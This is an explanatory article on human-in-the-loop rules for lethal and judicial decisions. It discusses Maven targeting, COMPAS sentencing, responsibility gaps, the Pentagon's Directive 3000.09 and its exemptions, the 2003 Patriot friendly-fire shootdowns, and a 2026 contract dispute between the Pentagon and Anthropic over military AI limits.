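# Human-in-the-Loop Requirements for Lethal and Judicial Decisions

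## What human-in-the-loop rules require and why they exist

A human-in-the-loop rule requires a person to take part when a machine helps make a decision about someone else. Armed forces apply such rules to attacks, courts to sentencing, and public agencies to benefits. *Humans in the Loop* (Crootof, Kaminski and Price, 2023) cites a count of more than forty US government policies that require people to oversee or take part in algorithmic decisions. Some rules give the person a real choice, while others require little more than a signature. In either case, the person may be held responsible for the result.

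An officer makes one such decision using Maven Smart System, the Pentagon's main AI software for targeting. A computer-vision model labels an object in live drone video as a potential target, and a yellow box marks it on the screen. The officer selects the object, compares the weapons within reach by distance, fuel and time to strike, picks one, orders the strike and watches its effects, all in one program. The Defense Department's public demonstrations show this sequence, according to *What Is Maven Smart System, and What Does It Do?*, a 2026 explainer from CSIS, a Washington think tank. US forces used the system to help strike more than 1,000 targets in the first 24 hours of the war in Iran.

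The other takes place in a courtroom in Barron County, Wisconsin, on February 15, 2013. Judge James Babler was sentencing Paul Zilly, who had stolen a push lawnmower and some tools. The prosecutor had recommended a year in county jail with supervision afterwards, and Zilly's lawyer had agreed. But COMPAS, a commercial program that scores a defendant's risk of reoffending, had rated Zilly a high risk for future violent crime. Babler called the assessment "about as bad as it could be", rejected the deal and imposed two years in state prison. Nine months later, as ProPublica's *Machine Bias* recounts, the program's creator testified that he had not designed it for sentencing. Babler then cut the term to 18 months, which he thought was probably what he would have given without the score. Decision-makers rarely estimate how much software affected their decisions, but by Babler's estimate the score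 had added six months.

In both cases, a person's act gave the software's output legal or physical effect. The order is still the officer's and the sentence is still the judge's, even though software found the target and calculated the score. Judge Babler had lawyers in front of him, a public record and a later hearing at which he could change his mind, whereas nobody can recall a strike after it lands.

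### In, on and out of the loop

With a human *in* the loop, the system cannot act until a person approves the particular action. With a human *on* the loop, the system acts by itself while a person watches and can stop it. With the human *out* of the loop (some writers say "off"), nobody approves or watches, as when a hiring program rejects applicants no recruiter has seen. Scholars disagree about who counts as "in the loop". Crootof and colleagues include supervisors on the loop and, deliberately, people who cannot do the job effectively, while other scholars count only a person with some meaningful influence on the result.

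These labels describe the person's position and little else. They don't specify when the person acts, and whether someone is in the loop depends on which step counts as the decision. In an example from Crootof and colleagues, an elevator passenger is in the loop if the task includes choosing a floor, but out of it if the task is only moving the car. The same ambiguity affects weapons. In 2018 the International Committee of the Red Cross proposed defining autonomy by the functions of selecting and attacking targets. That definition leaves out the people who build and run software that only recommends targets, although their work can have lethal results.

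A human in the loop needs accurate information as much as the power to act. *Moral Crumple Zones* (Elish, 2019) describes the control room at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant during the partial meltdown of 1979. The operators had no direct indicator of the cooling water level in the steam generator tank, so they had to infer it from another tank. Because that tank stayed full throughout, they shut off pumps that the reactor badly needed.

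US Central Command has said that AI cuts some processes from days or hours to as little as seconds, the journalist Katrina Manson reports in Tech Policy Press' *Project Maven and the Age of AI Warfare*. In principle, the time saved could go to the person who must judge, but critics at a Washington hearing in September 2026 warned that targeting may outrun human checking (Oliverio, 2026, *AI military targeting may move faster than humans can authenticate, critics warn*). CSIS is more hopeful, arguing that Maven speeds up targeting without loss of rigour or judgment, but its figures measure speed, output and staff numbers, not the quality of the decisions.

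Finally, a person may lack any real power to refuse. An interface can remove that power without anyone changing the rule, and an overseer left with one option is still in the loop by the usual definition. In *Don't blame me*, Faas, Uth and colleagues (2026) ran an experiment in which an AI system limited a human overseer to six, four, two or one possible interventions.

Human review can fail through automation bias or nominal review. *Automation bias* is the tendency to follow a machine's suggestion even when other evidence shows it is wrong. *Nominal review* is human approval that formally meets the rule but has no real chance of changing the outcome. Either can occur without the other. A reviewer with plenty of time and full authority may still defer to the software. If reviewers have only ten seconds per case, even an alert, sceptical one may be unable to act on their doubts.

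### What the person is there to do

Lawmakers seldom explain why they want a person in the process. Crootof and colleagues list nine possible reasons, some of which, such as protecting the person's job, have nothing to do with the quality of the decision. For decisions about force, liberty and income, four purposes matter most.

The most familiar reason for requiring a human in the loop is to catch errors. After a class action over false fraud accusations, Michigan agreed to involve a person in every fraud determination by its unemployment agency.

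A person can also judge the individual case. A program's output may be sound for a population but wrong for a particular defendant or patient. Crootof and colleagues give the example of software that estimates the risk of a treatment on the assumption that blood transfusions are available. A doctor who knows that the patient is a Jehovah's Witness should adjust the estimate. But the more freely reviewers make adjustments, the less consistently similar cases are treated, and consistency is one of the main reasons for using software.

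Respect for the person affected is harder to define. On the strong version, letting a machine decide someone's fate treats that person as a bundle of data, and only a human decision avoids the insult. On a weaker version, respect consists of what a human can provide, such as a hearing or a reason. Neither fits war easily, since the target of a strike gets no hearing. Sparrow (2007), in *Killer Robots*, proposes instead that the least an army owes its enemies is that someone accept responsibility for the decision to kill them.

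The remaining purpose of human-in-the-loop rules is to ensure that someone can be held responsible, whether in law, in a disciplinary process or in public.

A rule can achieve one of these purposes and fail at another because their requirements differ. Responsibility, in the thin sense of a name on a file, requires only a signature, while catching errors requires evidence independent of the software and time to weigh it. At Zilly's first hearing, for example, a judge told him in open court what the score had contributed, and the sentence was clearly the judge's. But nobody had yet established that the score's designer had not meant it for sentencing, so the hearing was a poor check on the software.

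The purposes can also conflict. If reviewers make a system less accurate overall, a rule meant to catch errors has failed, but a rule meant to show respect may still be worth the lost accuracy. Crootof and colleagues cite a 2021 study by Kirsten Martin and Ari Waldman, who found that the more AI contributed to a legal decision, the less legitimate people thought it was (though the source of the data mattered far more). An agency could therefore make its decisions look more legitimate by adding a person who contributes nothing to them.

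### Five forms of rule

A *design requirement* binds whoever builds the system, before any particular decision arises. US weapons policy requires designers to allow for "appropriate levels of human judgment" over the use of force. Crootof and colleagues suggest that lawmakers could require self-driving cars to alert drivers and give them enough time to assess the road before taking over. Such rules can give people the means to exercise judgment but cannot ensure that they do so.

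Under *prior approval of a system*, an authority examines the machine before anyone may use it. Aviation regulators do this with autopilots, but Elish identifies a weakness in their approach. They count an autopilot as working correctly as long as it gives the pilot the specified time to take control. The certificate covers the software, but no certificate covers the handover between software and pilot, where many accidents arise. If the aircraft crashes even though the autopilot met its specification, only the pilot can be at fault under this standard.

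*Approval of each decision* is the strict form of human-in-the-loop control. It is attractive for lethal force because it ties a person to every outcome, but it is also the form most prone to nominal review when cases arrive quickly. Approval can take very little effort. In 2015, Tesla proposed that drivers "sign off" on each automated lane change by clicking the turn signal.

*Review on request* happens after the machine's decision, and only if the affected person asks for it. European data protection law includes a right to obtain human intervention, but Tech Policy Press' *Human in the Loop Systems Are No Panacea for AI Accountability* notes that there is no guidance on how to judge the quality of that review. Reviewing only on request saves reviewers' time for contested cases. But it depends on people knowing that a machine made the decision and having the energy to object, and the people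 most hurt by a bad decision may have neither the knowledge nor the energy.

A *duty to give reasons* requires the official to explain the result. French administrative law goes further and requires the official to understand and explain how the algorithm reached its recommendation. An official may be unable to meet this demanding standard if the vendor keeps its formula secret, as the maker of COMPAS did. An official who does not understand the algorithm can only rationalise its recommendation afterwards. Still, a written reason gives a court or an ombudsman something to test, unlike a bare approval.

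### Who answers for the outcome

Much of the demand for human involvement comes from the fear that otherwise nobody will be held responsible for harm. Matthias, in *The responsibility gap* (2004), named this fear and gave the standard argument for it. People are responsible for what they control, and control requires knowing the relevant facts and being able to choose among alternatives. This works well enough for ordinary devices because the manual describes what the device will do, so the operator is responsible for normal use and the manufacturer for defects. For example, someone who burns down a house with a candle is at fault, unless the candle exploded because of a defect, in which case the manufacturer is.

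A machine that keeps learning after it leaves the factory disrupts this division. Matthias imagines an elevator system that adapts to traffic in an office tower and one day strands an executive on the 34th floor, at great cost to the business. The manufacturer could not have predicted the failure, because the system had changed its own settings in use, and nobody else had enough control over it. A harm like this, for which no one can justly be blamed, is called a responsibility gap.

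In a footnote, Matthias too quickly dismisses human review, the apparently obvious remedy. He argues that if every machine could have an expert checking it, nobody would need the machine. This works for his example, a cancer-detection program for rural areas without an experienced pathologist, but much less well for Maven and COMPAS, because armies and courts already employ people who can make these judgments and adopt software for other reasons, including speed. His objection still has some force, because buyers who want software for its speed will want to shorten a slow, careful check before anything else.

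Sparrow applies the argument to war. He imagines an autonomous aircraft that deliberately bombs soldiers who have surrendered, and asks who could be put on trial. The programmers may have disclosed the risk, and in any case an autonomous system can make choices they neither foresaw nor encouraged. The commander accepted a risk by sending the aircraft, much as an artillery officer does, but the comparison weakens the more the machine chooses its own targets. The machine cannot suffer, so it cannot be punished. Because a just war requires that someone can justly be held responsible for the deaths in it, Sparrow concludes that armies should not use such weapons.

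Sparrow accepts that requiring human approval for lethal force would avoid the problem in the short to medium term. He doubts that this would last, because combat is speeding up, enemies can attack the communication links, and an army that waits for approval will be at a disadvantage against one that does not. He also raises a problem that arises even without advanced robots. If a pilot fires because a computer has wrongly marked an aircraft as hostile, it is unclear how far the pilot is to blame. This part of the paper bears most directly on the officer with the yellow box. The larger argument assumes more machine autonomy than Sparrow found in the weapons of his day.

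His critics think armies can fill the gap. Champagne and Tonkens, in *Bridging the responsibility gap in automated warfare*, propose "blank check" responsibility, under which a person of sufficiently high standing agrees to answer for whatever the machine does. Schulzke, in *Autonomous weapons and distributed responsibility*, would instead distribute responsibility across the military chain of command. The central question is whether responsibility requires control or whether someone can simply accept it. If Matthias is right about control, the blank check fails, because volunteering for blame does not make the blame just. Schulzke's answer fares better, since superiors do decide where and how to use a weapon, but if many officers share the blame, each may feel little of it.

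It also matters which responsibility gap one wants to close. The philosophers Santoni de Sio and Mecacci distinguish four, and *Crisis Governance at the Joints* (2026) summarises them: one concerns blame, two concern explaining what happened, morally and to the public, and one concerns being in a position to prevent harm. A general who accepts responsibility in advance for whatever a weapon does helps with blame at most, and does not make the next strike less likely to go wrong.

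Elish worries about the reverse mistake, blaming the wrong person. A car's crumple zone absorbs the force of a crash to protect the driver. A *moral crumple zone* is a human operator who takes the blame for a failure they had little control over, which protects the technology's reputation. Early headlines about Three Mile Island blamed human error, but managers had ignored recurring trouble with the filters, and operators could not tell the state of the reactor from the control room. After a self-driving Uber test car killed a pedestrian in Arizona in March 2018, the local police chief said that the company was probably not at fault and that the safety driver might face charges. Investigators later found that the software had misclassified the pedestrian, and that the car's built-in safety features, which would probably have stopped it in time, were off whenever Uber's own system was driving.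 Concerns remained that the driver had been looking at her phone. On Elish's account, an operator who is partly at fault can still be a moral crumple zone if they receive more blame than their control over the failure warrants.

Operators are not always blamed when an automated system fails. In the 1980s the Therac-25, a computerised radiation therapy machine, gave patients massive overdoses, and blame went to the manufacturer and its software. Elish suggests that the technicians escaped blame because patients' reports of pain were their only sign of a malfunction, and because the press took up the story only after months of inquiry. If she is right, an operator is most likely to become a crumple zone when the accident is public at once and the operator was visibly present. An airstrike that hits civilians often meets both conditions. But this inference rests on a handful of cases, and Elish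 is writing about public blame, not legal liability.

Crootof and colleagues report that US judges regularly blame accidents involving robots on a human in the loop rather than on the people who designed or deployed the system. *Unsafe at any AUC* (2026) describes the same shift in medicine, in which a chatbot recommends a dangerous drug and the nurse whose job is now to check the chatbot takes the blame for missing the error. A human-in-the-loop rule can close the responsibility gap by creating a moral crumple zone, in which there is always a person to blame, even if that person could not have done anything. *Formalising Human-in-the-Loop* (2025) calls this "scapegoating" and argues that the law should assign responsibility according to what each arrangement lets the human do.

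Crootof and colleagues write that holding the human responsible may be legitimate if that person had the power, information, judgment and time to make the final decision. Judge Babler had the power and the time at both of Zilly's hearings, but he knew what the score was for only at the November hearing.

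## The Pentagon's directive on autonomous weapons

Directive 3000.09, an internal Defense Department policy, requires US weapons to allow for "appropriate levels of human judgment." Deputy Secretary Ashton Carter signed the first version, *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2012). Kathleen Hicks, who later held the same post, signed its replacement, *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023). According to Human Rights Watch, no country had published such a detailed policy before 2012. The directive binds only the Defense Department, so it does not cover the CIA, which has also used armed drones.

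According to the Congressional Research Service's *Defense Primer* (2026), the directive does not ban autonomous weapons or require a person to control each weapon by hand, contrary to some news reports.

### Neither a ban nor a human in the loop

Michael Horowitz, who directed the Pentagon's Emerging Capabilities Policy Office when the revised directive came out, told reporters that it "does not prohibit the development of any particular weapon system", according to Breaking Defense. The directive requires extra approval for some weapons but bans none, not even those that select human beings as targets.

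The judgment requirement applies to the design of both autonomous and semi-autonomous weapons, and it covers the judgment of commanders as well as operators. The directive does not use the phrase "human in the loop" or include a general requirement that a person approve each shot. The Congressional Research Service explains that the judgment can consist of broader decisions about how, when, where and why to use a weapon. For example, a commander who studies a stretch of sea, concludes that only enemy warships are there, and launches a weapon that finds and attacks ships by itself has exercised judgment, even if the weapon selects a target hours later.

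The directive requires an interface that shows trained operators which actions are theirs and which are the system's, keeps them informed of the system's status, and gives them clear procedures for switching functions on and off. It sets no minimum time for a decision. People who authorise, direct or operate these weapons must do so with "appropriate care" and within the law of war and their rules of engagement (the military's orders on when troops may fire). The directive specifies no penalty for failing to do so.

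The directive is a policy, not a statute, so the executive branch can change it without a vote in Congress. A presidential memorandum of June 2026 ordered the Pentagon to update the directive within 90 days, as Basumallik, Jumper and Arnold note in *The NDAA* (2026).

### How the Pentagon sorts weapons

The Pentagon defines an *autonomous weapon system* as one that, once switched on, can select and attack targets "without further intervention by an operator". Some autonomous weapons are also *operator-supervised*, meaning they are designed to let an operator end an engagement "before unacceptable levels of damage occur". The military intends to use a *semi-autonomous weapon system* only against individual targets, or specific target groups, that an operator has selected. The Congressional Research Service matches these three categories to the more familiar labels "human out of the loop",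 "on the loop" and "in the loop", respectively.

Semi-autonomous weapons fit the term "human in the loop" only loosely. Their software may find and track possible targets, point them out to the operator, rank the ones the operator has chosen, decide when to fire and guide the weapon to the target. The operator has to decide only what to attack. A "fire and forget" missile counts as semi-autonomous even if its seeker locks on after launch, when the operator may have no further control. The Department of Defense relies on tactics and procedures to "maximize the probability" that the seeker will find only what the operator chose. A missile could therefore hit something nobody selected and still count as semi-autonomous.

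The Harpy, an Israeli drone in use since the early 1990s, searches for enemy radar emitters and destroys them. It is arguably autonomous by the Pentagon's definition, according to Just Security's *The Pentagon's Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don't Need an Overhaul*, because the operator chooses only the kind of target and the drone selects the particular radar.

Other weapons can fall on either side of the line, depending on how an army uses them. Just Security gives the example of Anduril's Altius drones, which can recognise and track targets and coordinate attacks as a swarm. The company has marketed them as having an operator on the loop, yet its chief executive said in a 2023 interview that the operator must still decide whether to attack each target. Without that step, the same drone would be autonomous. The directive treats a weapon with both autonomous and semi-autonomous modes as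 autonomous for review purposes. But under its wording, the classification depends on how the military intends the weapon to function, and the military can change its intention more easily than the hardware.

### A tank formation that scatters

The 2012 version used the phrase "specific target group" without defining it. In 2023 the Department of Defense defined it as a discrete group of potential targets, such as a particular flight of enemy aircraft or "a particular formation of enemy tanks". A general class of targets, or a type such as one model of tank, does not count.

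Just Security tests this definition on a hard case. A brigade launches a drone swarm at a formation of enemy tanks that aerial reconnaissance spotted 20 minutes earlier. When the drones arrive, the tanks have split up to look for cover. The question is whether the swarm may hunt for them one by one.

At launch the swarm is clearly semi-autonomous, because an operator has selected the formation, which is one of the Pentagon's own examples of a specific target group. Once the tanks scatter, the classification depends on what the operator selected. If the operator selected the formation, the target no longer exists. If the operator selected those particular vehicles, each remains a selected target wherever it hides, and the swarm only has to find it again. But a drone can recognise a model of tank far more easily than it can tell one tank of that model from another, and a swarm that attacks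 every tank of the right model is attacking a type, which the definition excludes.

Bounding the search area limits the damage but doesn't settle the question, because the area may contain a tank that was never part of the formation. According to Just Security, even a bounded search would arguably break the link to the original human judgment.

Another provision of the directive comes closer to an answer by requiring every weapon it covers, including semi-autonomous ones, to complete its attack within a time and area consistent with what the commander and operator intended. A weapon that cannot do so must break off or get further input from an operator. If the commander meant to hit a particular formation on a particular road, the swarm should stop or ask. If the commander meant to hit any tank in the valley until dark, the swarm could continue, but it would then be acting as an autonomous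 weapon and would need the corresponding approval. The answer depends largely on what the commander intended, which the commander may never have spelled out because nobody expected the tanks to move.

Jamming would make the choice starker, since a swarm that cannot contact its operator can only stop or select targets without approval. In 2012, the Department of Defense explicitly required that semi-autonomous weapons on unmanned platforms be incapable of selecting new targets after losing communications. The 2023 version omits this provision. The drafters may have thought it redundant, since a weapon designed to select new targets would be autonomous by definition, but it was one of the few places where the policy specified for engineers what a machine must not do without human supervision.

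Four senior officials have a part in approving the swarm if it is classified as autonomous, but no senior official in Washington has to review it if it is classified as semi-autonomous. If the swarm attacks the scattered tanks in a way that violates the law of war, it is unclear, according to Just Security, whether the commander who approved the original target would bear responsibility.

### Tests, lawyers and signatures

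The directive requires testing for both autonomous and semi-autonomous weapons. Engineers verify the hardware and software, then try the weapon in realistic conditions against an adversary who adapts and uses countermeasures. They also look for "unanticipated emergent behavior", meaning actions that nobody designed the system to take. For weapons that use AI, they must confirm that they can quickly reprogram the algorithms with new data.

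The duty continues after the first round of operational tests. Testers check that software changes have not damaged the weapon's safety features, and they examine each new operating state if the Pentagon's director of operational testing tells them to. If a change affects how the weapon moves from one state to another, the whole system may need operational testing again. According to the Congressional Research Service, this covers changes that result from machine learning. On paper, the directive addresses the problem that worried Matthias, a machine whose behaviour changes after it leaves the factory, but it does so by retesting the machine, not by assigning responsibility for it.

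The armed services must also certify that they have trained operators to exercise appropriate judgment. Their lawyers must review each planned purchase or modification for consistency with domestic and international law, in particular the law of war. These requirements apply no matter how autonomous the weapon is.

Human Rights Watch objects that the 2023 version weakened the purpose of the tests. In 2012 the measures were meant to "ensure" that weapons worked as expected, but now they are meant to provide "sufficient confidence" that they will. The newer phrase is more accurate, since no test can guarantee how a weapon will behave in war, but it does not specify how much confidence is sufficient, or for whom.

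Human Rights Watch also criticises a change in the definition of an "unintended engagement", the kind of accident the directive is meant to prevent. The old definition covered force that *damaged* people or objects nobody meant to target, while the new one covers force *against* them. The group fears that a strike would no longer count if it hit the right target but also wrecked civilian infrastructure nearby. A Pentagon official told the group that the aim was to broaden the definition. Both versions also include unacceptable collateral damage, so the change probably matters less than the group suggests.

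Unless an exemption applies, autonomous weapons need a further layer of approval, the *senior review*, once before formal development and again before fielding. For major programs, formal development begins at what the Pentagon calls Milestone B. Fielding is when troops receive the weapon for operational use. Research, early prototypes and field experiments come before both stages, and Horowitz confirmed that the directive's reviews do not cover them. A prototype that goes into operational use, however, counts as fielded.

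| | Before formal development | Before fielding |
|---|---|---|
| Who signs (2012) | Under secretaries for policy and for acquisition, technology and logistics; chairman of the Joint Chiefs | The same three officials |
| Who signs (2023) | Under secretaries for policy and for research and engineering; vice chairman of the Joint Chiefs | Under secretaries for policy and for acquisition and sustainment; vice chairman of the Joint Chiefs |
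| Human judgment | The design gives commanders and operators the means to exercise it | Demonstrations show that equipment, doctrine and training allow it |
| Testing | Plans for realistic tests exist | Tests have assessed the weapon in realistic conditions, including enemy action |
| Control of failures | The design minimises their likelihood and consequences | Safeguards are in place, along with monitoring for changes in data, use and surroundings |
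| Law | Preliminary legal review complete | Legal review complete |

All three officials must approve at each stage. Otherwise, the flow chart in the 2023 version ends with an instruction not to develop or field the system. A weapon already approved needs a new review if its algorithms, missions, surroundings or targets change enough to put it outside the earlier approval. Human Rights Watch thinks this rule may have been prompted by the history of armed drones, which escaped proper review because they first went into service unarmed, for surveillance.

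The 2023 version also set up a working group to support the reviewers. Paul Scharre of the Center for a New American Security, a Washington think tank, told Breaking Defense that program managers had previously not known whom to approach or how to start a review. Michael Klare of the Arms Control Association thought the clearer procedure amounted to a green light. Both may be right, because a cautious official who doesn't know how to start a review may decide not to build the weapon.

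### Exemptions and the waiver

Four kinds of weapon are exempt from the senior review. The largest group is semi-autonomous weapons that the military does not intend to act autonomously in any mode. The second is operator-supervised weapons that defend staffed bases and crewed vehicles, ships and aircraft against attacks too fast or too numerous for a human to handle. The 2023 version added a third, operator-supervised weapons that defend remotely piloted or autonomous vehicles and vessels. The fourth is autonomous weapons that use only non-lethal, non-kinetic force, such as electronic jamming, against equipment.

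The defensive exemptions apply only to weapons that target *materiel*, meaning equipment. The Department of Defense's 2012 wording instead barred exempt defensive systems from "selecting humans as targets". The difference between equipment and people can be small in practice, since enemy tanks tend to have people inside, as Zachary Kallenborn, a researcher at George Mason University, pointed out to Breaking Defense. He also thought the new exemption depended heavily on the word "defending". For example, a supply-carrying robot dog might come under attack in enemy territory, so the army could give it an autonomous cannon to protect itself without asking senior officials. The robot could then fight if it wandered near a tank formation.

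Exempt weapons still have to meet the design standard, pass the tests and undergo legal review, but they avoid scrutiny by officials outside the service that wants them. Under the Pentagon's acquisition rules, programs are supposed to document why an exemption applies, before development and again before fielding. But a service or agency has to ask before the working group will advise on whether a weapon needs review. A service eager to field the swarm from the tank example could classify it as semi-autonomous, write down its reasons and go ahead. Commanders would later need approval to use the swarm in a way the exemption doesn't cover. That requirement would apply once the tanks scattered, and an officer in the field would have to enforce it.

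The deputy secretary of defense can also waive the senior review in cases of "urgent military need", at the request of any one of the four officials who sign. The directive sets no time limit on a waiver and does not define urgency.

Under the 2012 directive, a waiver could not cover the legal review. The 2023 version has no such exception, so a waiver can now lift every requirement in the section on senior review, including the three officials' duty to verify that a legal review has taken place. Fielding an unreviewed weapon is still not lawful, because the services must conduct legal reviews under other parts of the directive and under separate Pentagon policies, which the waiver clause does not affect. The clause also leaves in place the basic requirement to design for human judgment. But in an urgent case, when a service is most likely to cut corners, a waiver can remove the senior officials'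 check on its work.

### What the public knows about the reviews

In March 2019, more than six years after the directive was issued, a Pentagon spokesperson told Breaking Defense that no weapon had yet needed the senior review, the directive's most demanding requirement. The outlet suggested that either no proposed weapon had the features that trigger a review, or any that did had received a waiver.

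Since then, officials have stopped answering the question. At a briefing for campaign groups on January 30, 2023, a Pentagon official told Human Rights Watch that he could not comment "on individual weapons systems". Reporters got the same reply that year, according to DefenseScoop's *After 3000.09 update, DOD stays quiet on lethal autonomous weapon reviews*. A spokesperson would not confirm that silence was official policy. The only hint that reviews may have begun came in August 2023, when a senior Pentagon expert on autonomy said that the department had "started that process" but that the details were classified.

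Congress responded in the defense act for fiscal 2025 by requiring the Pentagon to report annually to the defense committees, with the first report due by December 31, 2025 and the requirement ending four years later. Under the section, U.S. Congress' *Reports on approval and deployment of lethal autonomous weapon systems*, the Pentagon must list the lethal autonomous weapons it has approved, those that received waivers, those under review and those it turned down. DefenseScoop's *Congress to require rundown from DOD on approvals and deployments* (2024) points out that the reports must be unclassified, which could help the public. But they may have a classified annex, and the section doesn't require anyone to publish them.

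In the act for fiscal 2026, U.S. Congress' *Notification of waivers under Department of Defense Directive 3000.09* requires the Pentagon to tell the same committees about any waiver within 30 days, describing the weapon, the reasons for the waiver and how long it is expected to last. Congress also extended the annual lists to cover legal reviews.

These duties help Congress find out whether urgent-need waivers have become routine. But Basumallik and colleagues note that the Pentagon does not have to report when it extends a waiver beyond the expected period. After the first annual report, each later one covers only the time since the last, so a waiver from several years earlier might not appear again. They suggest requiring updates on extended and open-ended waivers. Exempt weapons are a larger gap. A defensive system that is exempt from senior review may appear on none of the four lists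 because it needs neither approval nor a waiver, even if it can select and destroy an aircraft by itself.

### The Patriot shootdowns of 2003

The Patriot, a US Army system that shoots down missiles and aircraft from the ground, is a weapon of this kind. Its crew supervises it, and in a heavy attack can let the computer pick targets and fire faster than a person could. During the invasion of Iraq in 2003, Patriot batteries shot down two allied aircraft, killing three airmen. The Pentagon had no directive on autonomy at the time, but the accidents show that human supervision can fail to prevent mistaken attacks by the class of weapons it later exempted.

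The first aircraft lost was a British Tornado returning to its base in Kuwait from a mission over Iraq in the early hours of March 23, 2003. The Ministry of Defence's *Aircraft Accident to Royal Air Force Tornado GR Mk4A ZG710* (2004), a summary of the RAF's inquiry, reconstructs what happened. As the pilot began to descend, the aircraft's flight path matched the profile of an anti-radiation missile, which homes in on radars. A symbol on the Patriot crew's screen showed such a missile coming straight at them. Their equipment sent the aircraft an electronic query that friendly aircraft answer automatically, and got no reply. The crew had about a minute to decide. They fired, and the pilot and navigator died instantly.

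Each of the crew's sources of information had failed. The missile profile in the Patriot's computer was very broad because its programmers had based it on anti-radiation missiles worldwide rather than on those Iraq was known to have. The Tornado's identification system had a fault, probably in its power supply, that did not show in the cockpit. Coalition aircraft also used simpler, unencrypted identification codes, but nobody had loaded them into the battery's equipment. The battery's communications gear was still on its way from the United States, so the crew reached headquarters by radio through a neighbouring battery and could not see the wider airspace.

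Their training made matters worse. Patriot crews learned to react quickly, fire early and trust the system, and this crew had little practice in spotting false alarms. The inquiry found that if they had waited, the computer would probably have reclassified the Tornado as its flight path changed. Government Executive's *Army describes Patriot missile friendly fire problems* (2003) quotes an Army briefing in which officers said that the Army had spent 12 years training Patriot control officers mainly to deal with ballistic missiles, and that some of the skills needed to keep track of aircraft had "atrophied".

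In early April a Patriot shot down a US Navy F/A-18, killing its pilot, Lieutenant Nathan White. In a third incident, a Patriot mistakenly tracked an American fighter, and the pilot attacked the battery's radar in response. The U.S. Army Research Laboratory said the two shootdowns made up 18 percent of all Patriot engagements in the campaign and called the rate unacceptable. Fox News, citing a later official review, reported that Patriots appeared to have shot down nine Iraqi missiles, which is consistent with the laboratory's figure, since two friendly aircraft in eleven engagements is 18 percent.

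The British inquiry found that the crew launched the missile at the Tornado, so the machine misidentified the target and people approved the shot. The accidents are sometimes described instead as a machine firing by itself, as when Breaking Defense says the launchers went off in error. Crootof and colleagues look for power, information, judgment and time in a responsible human. This crew had the power to hold fire but little of the other three. The case is therefore stronger evidence against relying on human supervision than a launcher firing by itself would be. In a fully automatic mode, the same crew would have had a harder task, because they would have had to notice the mistake and intervene with the same false picture on their screen.

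A task force of the Defense Science Board, which advises the secretary of defense, reviewed the incidents. According to SpaceNews, it concluded that the Patriot systems had too much autonomy and that their operators should have had a bigger role in choosing targets. A bigger role would have done little to protect the Tornado unless the operators also had better information. According to Arms Control Wonk's *Patriot Performance in Iraq*, the task force called the underlying weakness "not exactly a surprise" and was puzzled that it had never attracted enough support for a robust fix.

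The British inquiry found that the battery's crew had followed the rules of engagement, and that those rules were not robust enough to protect friendly aircraft. Its published summary lists contributing factors, including training, procedures, planning and missing equipment, but holds no individual responsible for the series of failures that killed two men. This outcome is nearly the opposite of Elish's moral crumple zone. The inquiry recommended a check of every aircraft's identification system after take-off, a cockpit warning for every kind of failure, and closer coordination between the people planning air routes and those running air defences.

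A senior review might have caught two problems behind the accident, the broad missile profile and the inadequate training, which are the kinds of problems reviewers must now look for before a system is fielded. It could not have foreseen that one battery would go to war without its communications gear. That failure arose in deployment, and the best safeguard against it is a commander who knows what information the crew lacks.

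The 2023 version may have increased this risk by extending the defensive exemption to "networked defense", in which the weapon and the base it protects are in different places. Scharre, who raised the change with Breaking Defense, said it fits the wider push to spread defences over a network. Breaking Defense reads the change as allowing the weapon to fire even if the network fails and nobody is on site. The directive does not expressly rule this out. It requires an operator-supervised weapon to have a design that lets an operator intervene, and a weapon with a severed link still has that design. The ability to fire without a link could save a base if an enemy jams the network before an attack, but it could also leave the supervisor in a worse position than the Patriot crew, who had a screen.

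### Who decides what is appropriate

Human Rights Watch objects mainly to the standard itself, because neither version of the directive explains what an "appropriate level" of human judgment is or who decides. The group prefers "meaningful human control", the phrase more common in treaty talks, because control includes both the mental judgment and the physical act of stopping a weapon. The 2023 version removed several references to "control". A Pentagon official told the group that the word had raised questions about how control differed from judgment, and that it was "cleaner" to drop it.

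The US government has openly defended the vagueness. In a 2018 white paper quoted by the Congressional Research Service, it argued that "there is not a fixed, one-size-fits-all level of human judgment" for every context. It said the right level can vary with the weapon, the kind of warfare and even the function within a single weapon. It made much the same argument at the United Nations in 2016.

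This is a convincing reason not to fix one level for all weapons. A ship's crew facing twenty incoming missiles cannot approve each interception, and requiring them to try would get them killed. But a drone operator who has watched a house for two days has time to approve a strike. The rival phrase "meaningful human control" would not remove the difficulty because, according to Just Security, it is just as ambiguous.

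But the reply does not address the other half of the complaint. A standard that depends on context can still become clearer with use. Courts have applied "reasonable care" to road accidents and surgery for generations, and because they publish their reasons, drivers and surgeons have some idea of what it requires. The Pentagon's standard has no comparable body of decisions. When a weapon goes through senior review, three officials decide what is appropriate, and the public does not learn what they decided or why. The service that wants a weapon makes the judgment itself if the weapon is exempt from that review. An outsider would learn more about whether one minute at a Patriot console is enough from the RAF's accident report than from anything the Pentagon has published about its reviews.

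## The 2026 dispute over military AI limits in the United States

Directive 3000.09 binds the Pentagon, but a company that sells it software can add its own limits in the contract. In early 2026 the Pentagon told Anthropic, which makes the AI model Claude, to drop two such limits, on lethal autonomous warfare and on mass surveillance of Americans. Anthropic refused, and the government moved to bar it from federal work. The dispute has led to two conflicting court rulings and influenced a presidential memorandum and a Senate bill on military AI.

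### From contract talks to a blacklist

US defense and intelligence agencies began using Claude in 2024. Anthropic's terms were looser for military users than for the public, according to the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026). They allowed offensive cyber operations and the analysis of foreign intelligence but always prohibited the two disputed uses. With those limits in force, the Pentagon gave Anthropic a Top Secret facility clearance and, in July 2025, an agreement worth up to $200 million.

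That autumn the two sides began discussing Claude's use on GenAI.mil, a Pentagon AI platform, and the Pentagon asked Anthropic to permit "all lawful uses". Anthropic agreed to lift most of its restrictions but kept these two. On January 9, 2026, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth extended the demand to every supplier in an AI strategy memorandum that required an "any lawful use" clause in every department contract for AI services.

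Hegseth met Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, on February 24. He called the company's concerns "understandable" but said that other vendors had never raised them. He gave Anthropic until 5 p.m. on February 27 to accept the clause. If it refused, the Pentagon would declare the company a supply-chain risk, or might instead invoke the Defense Production Act to compel it to supply Claude without the limits. The two threats are hard to reconcile, since the first treats Anthropic as a danger to national security and the second as essential.

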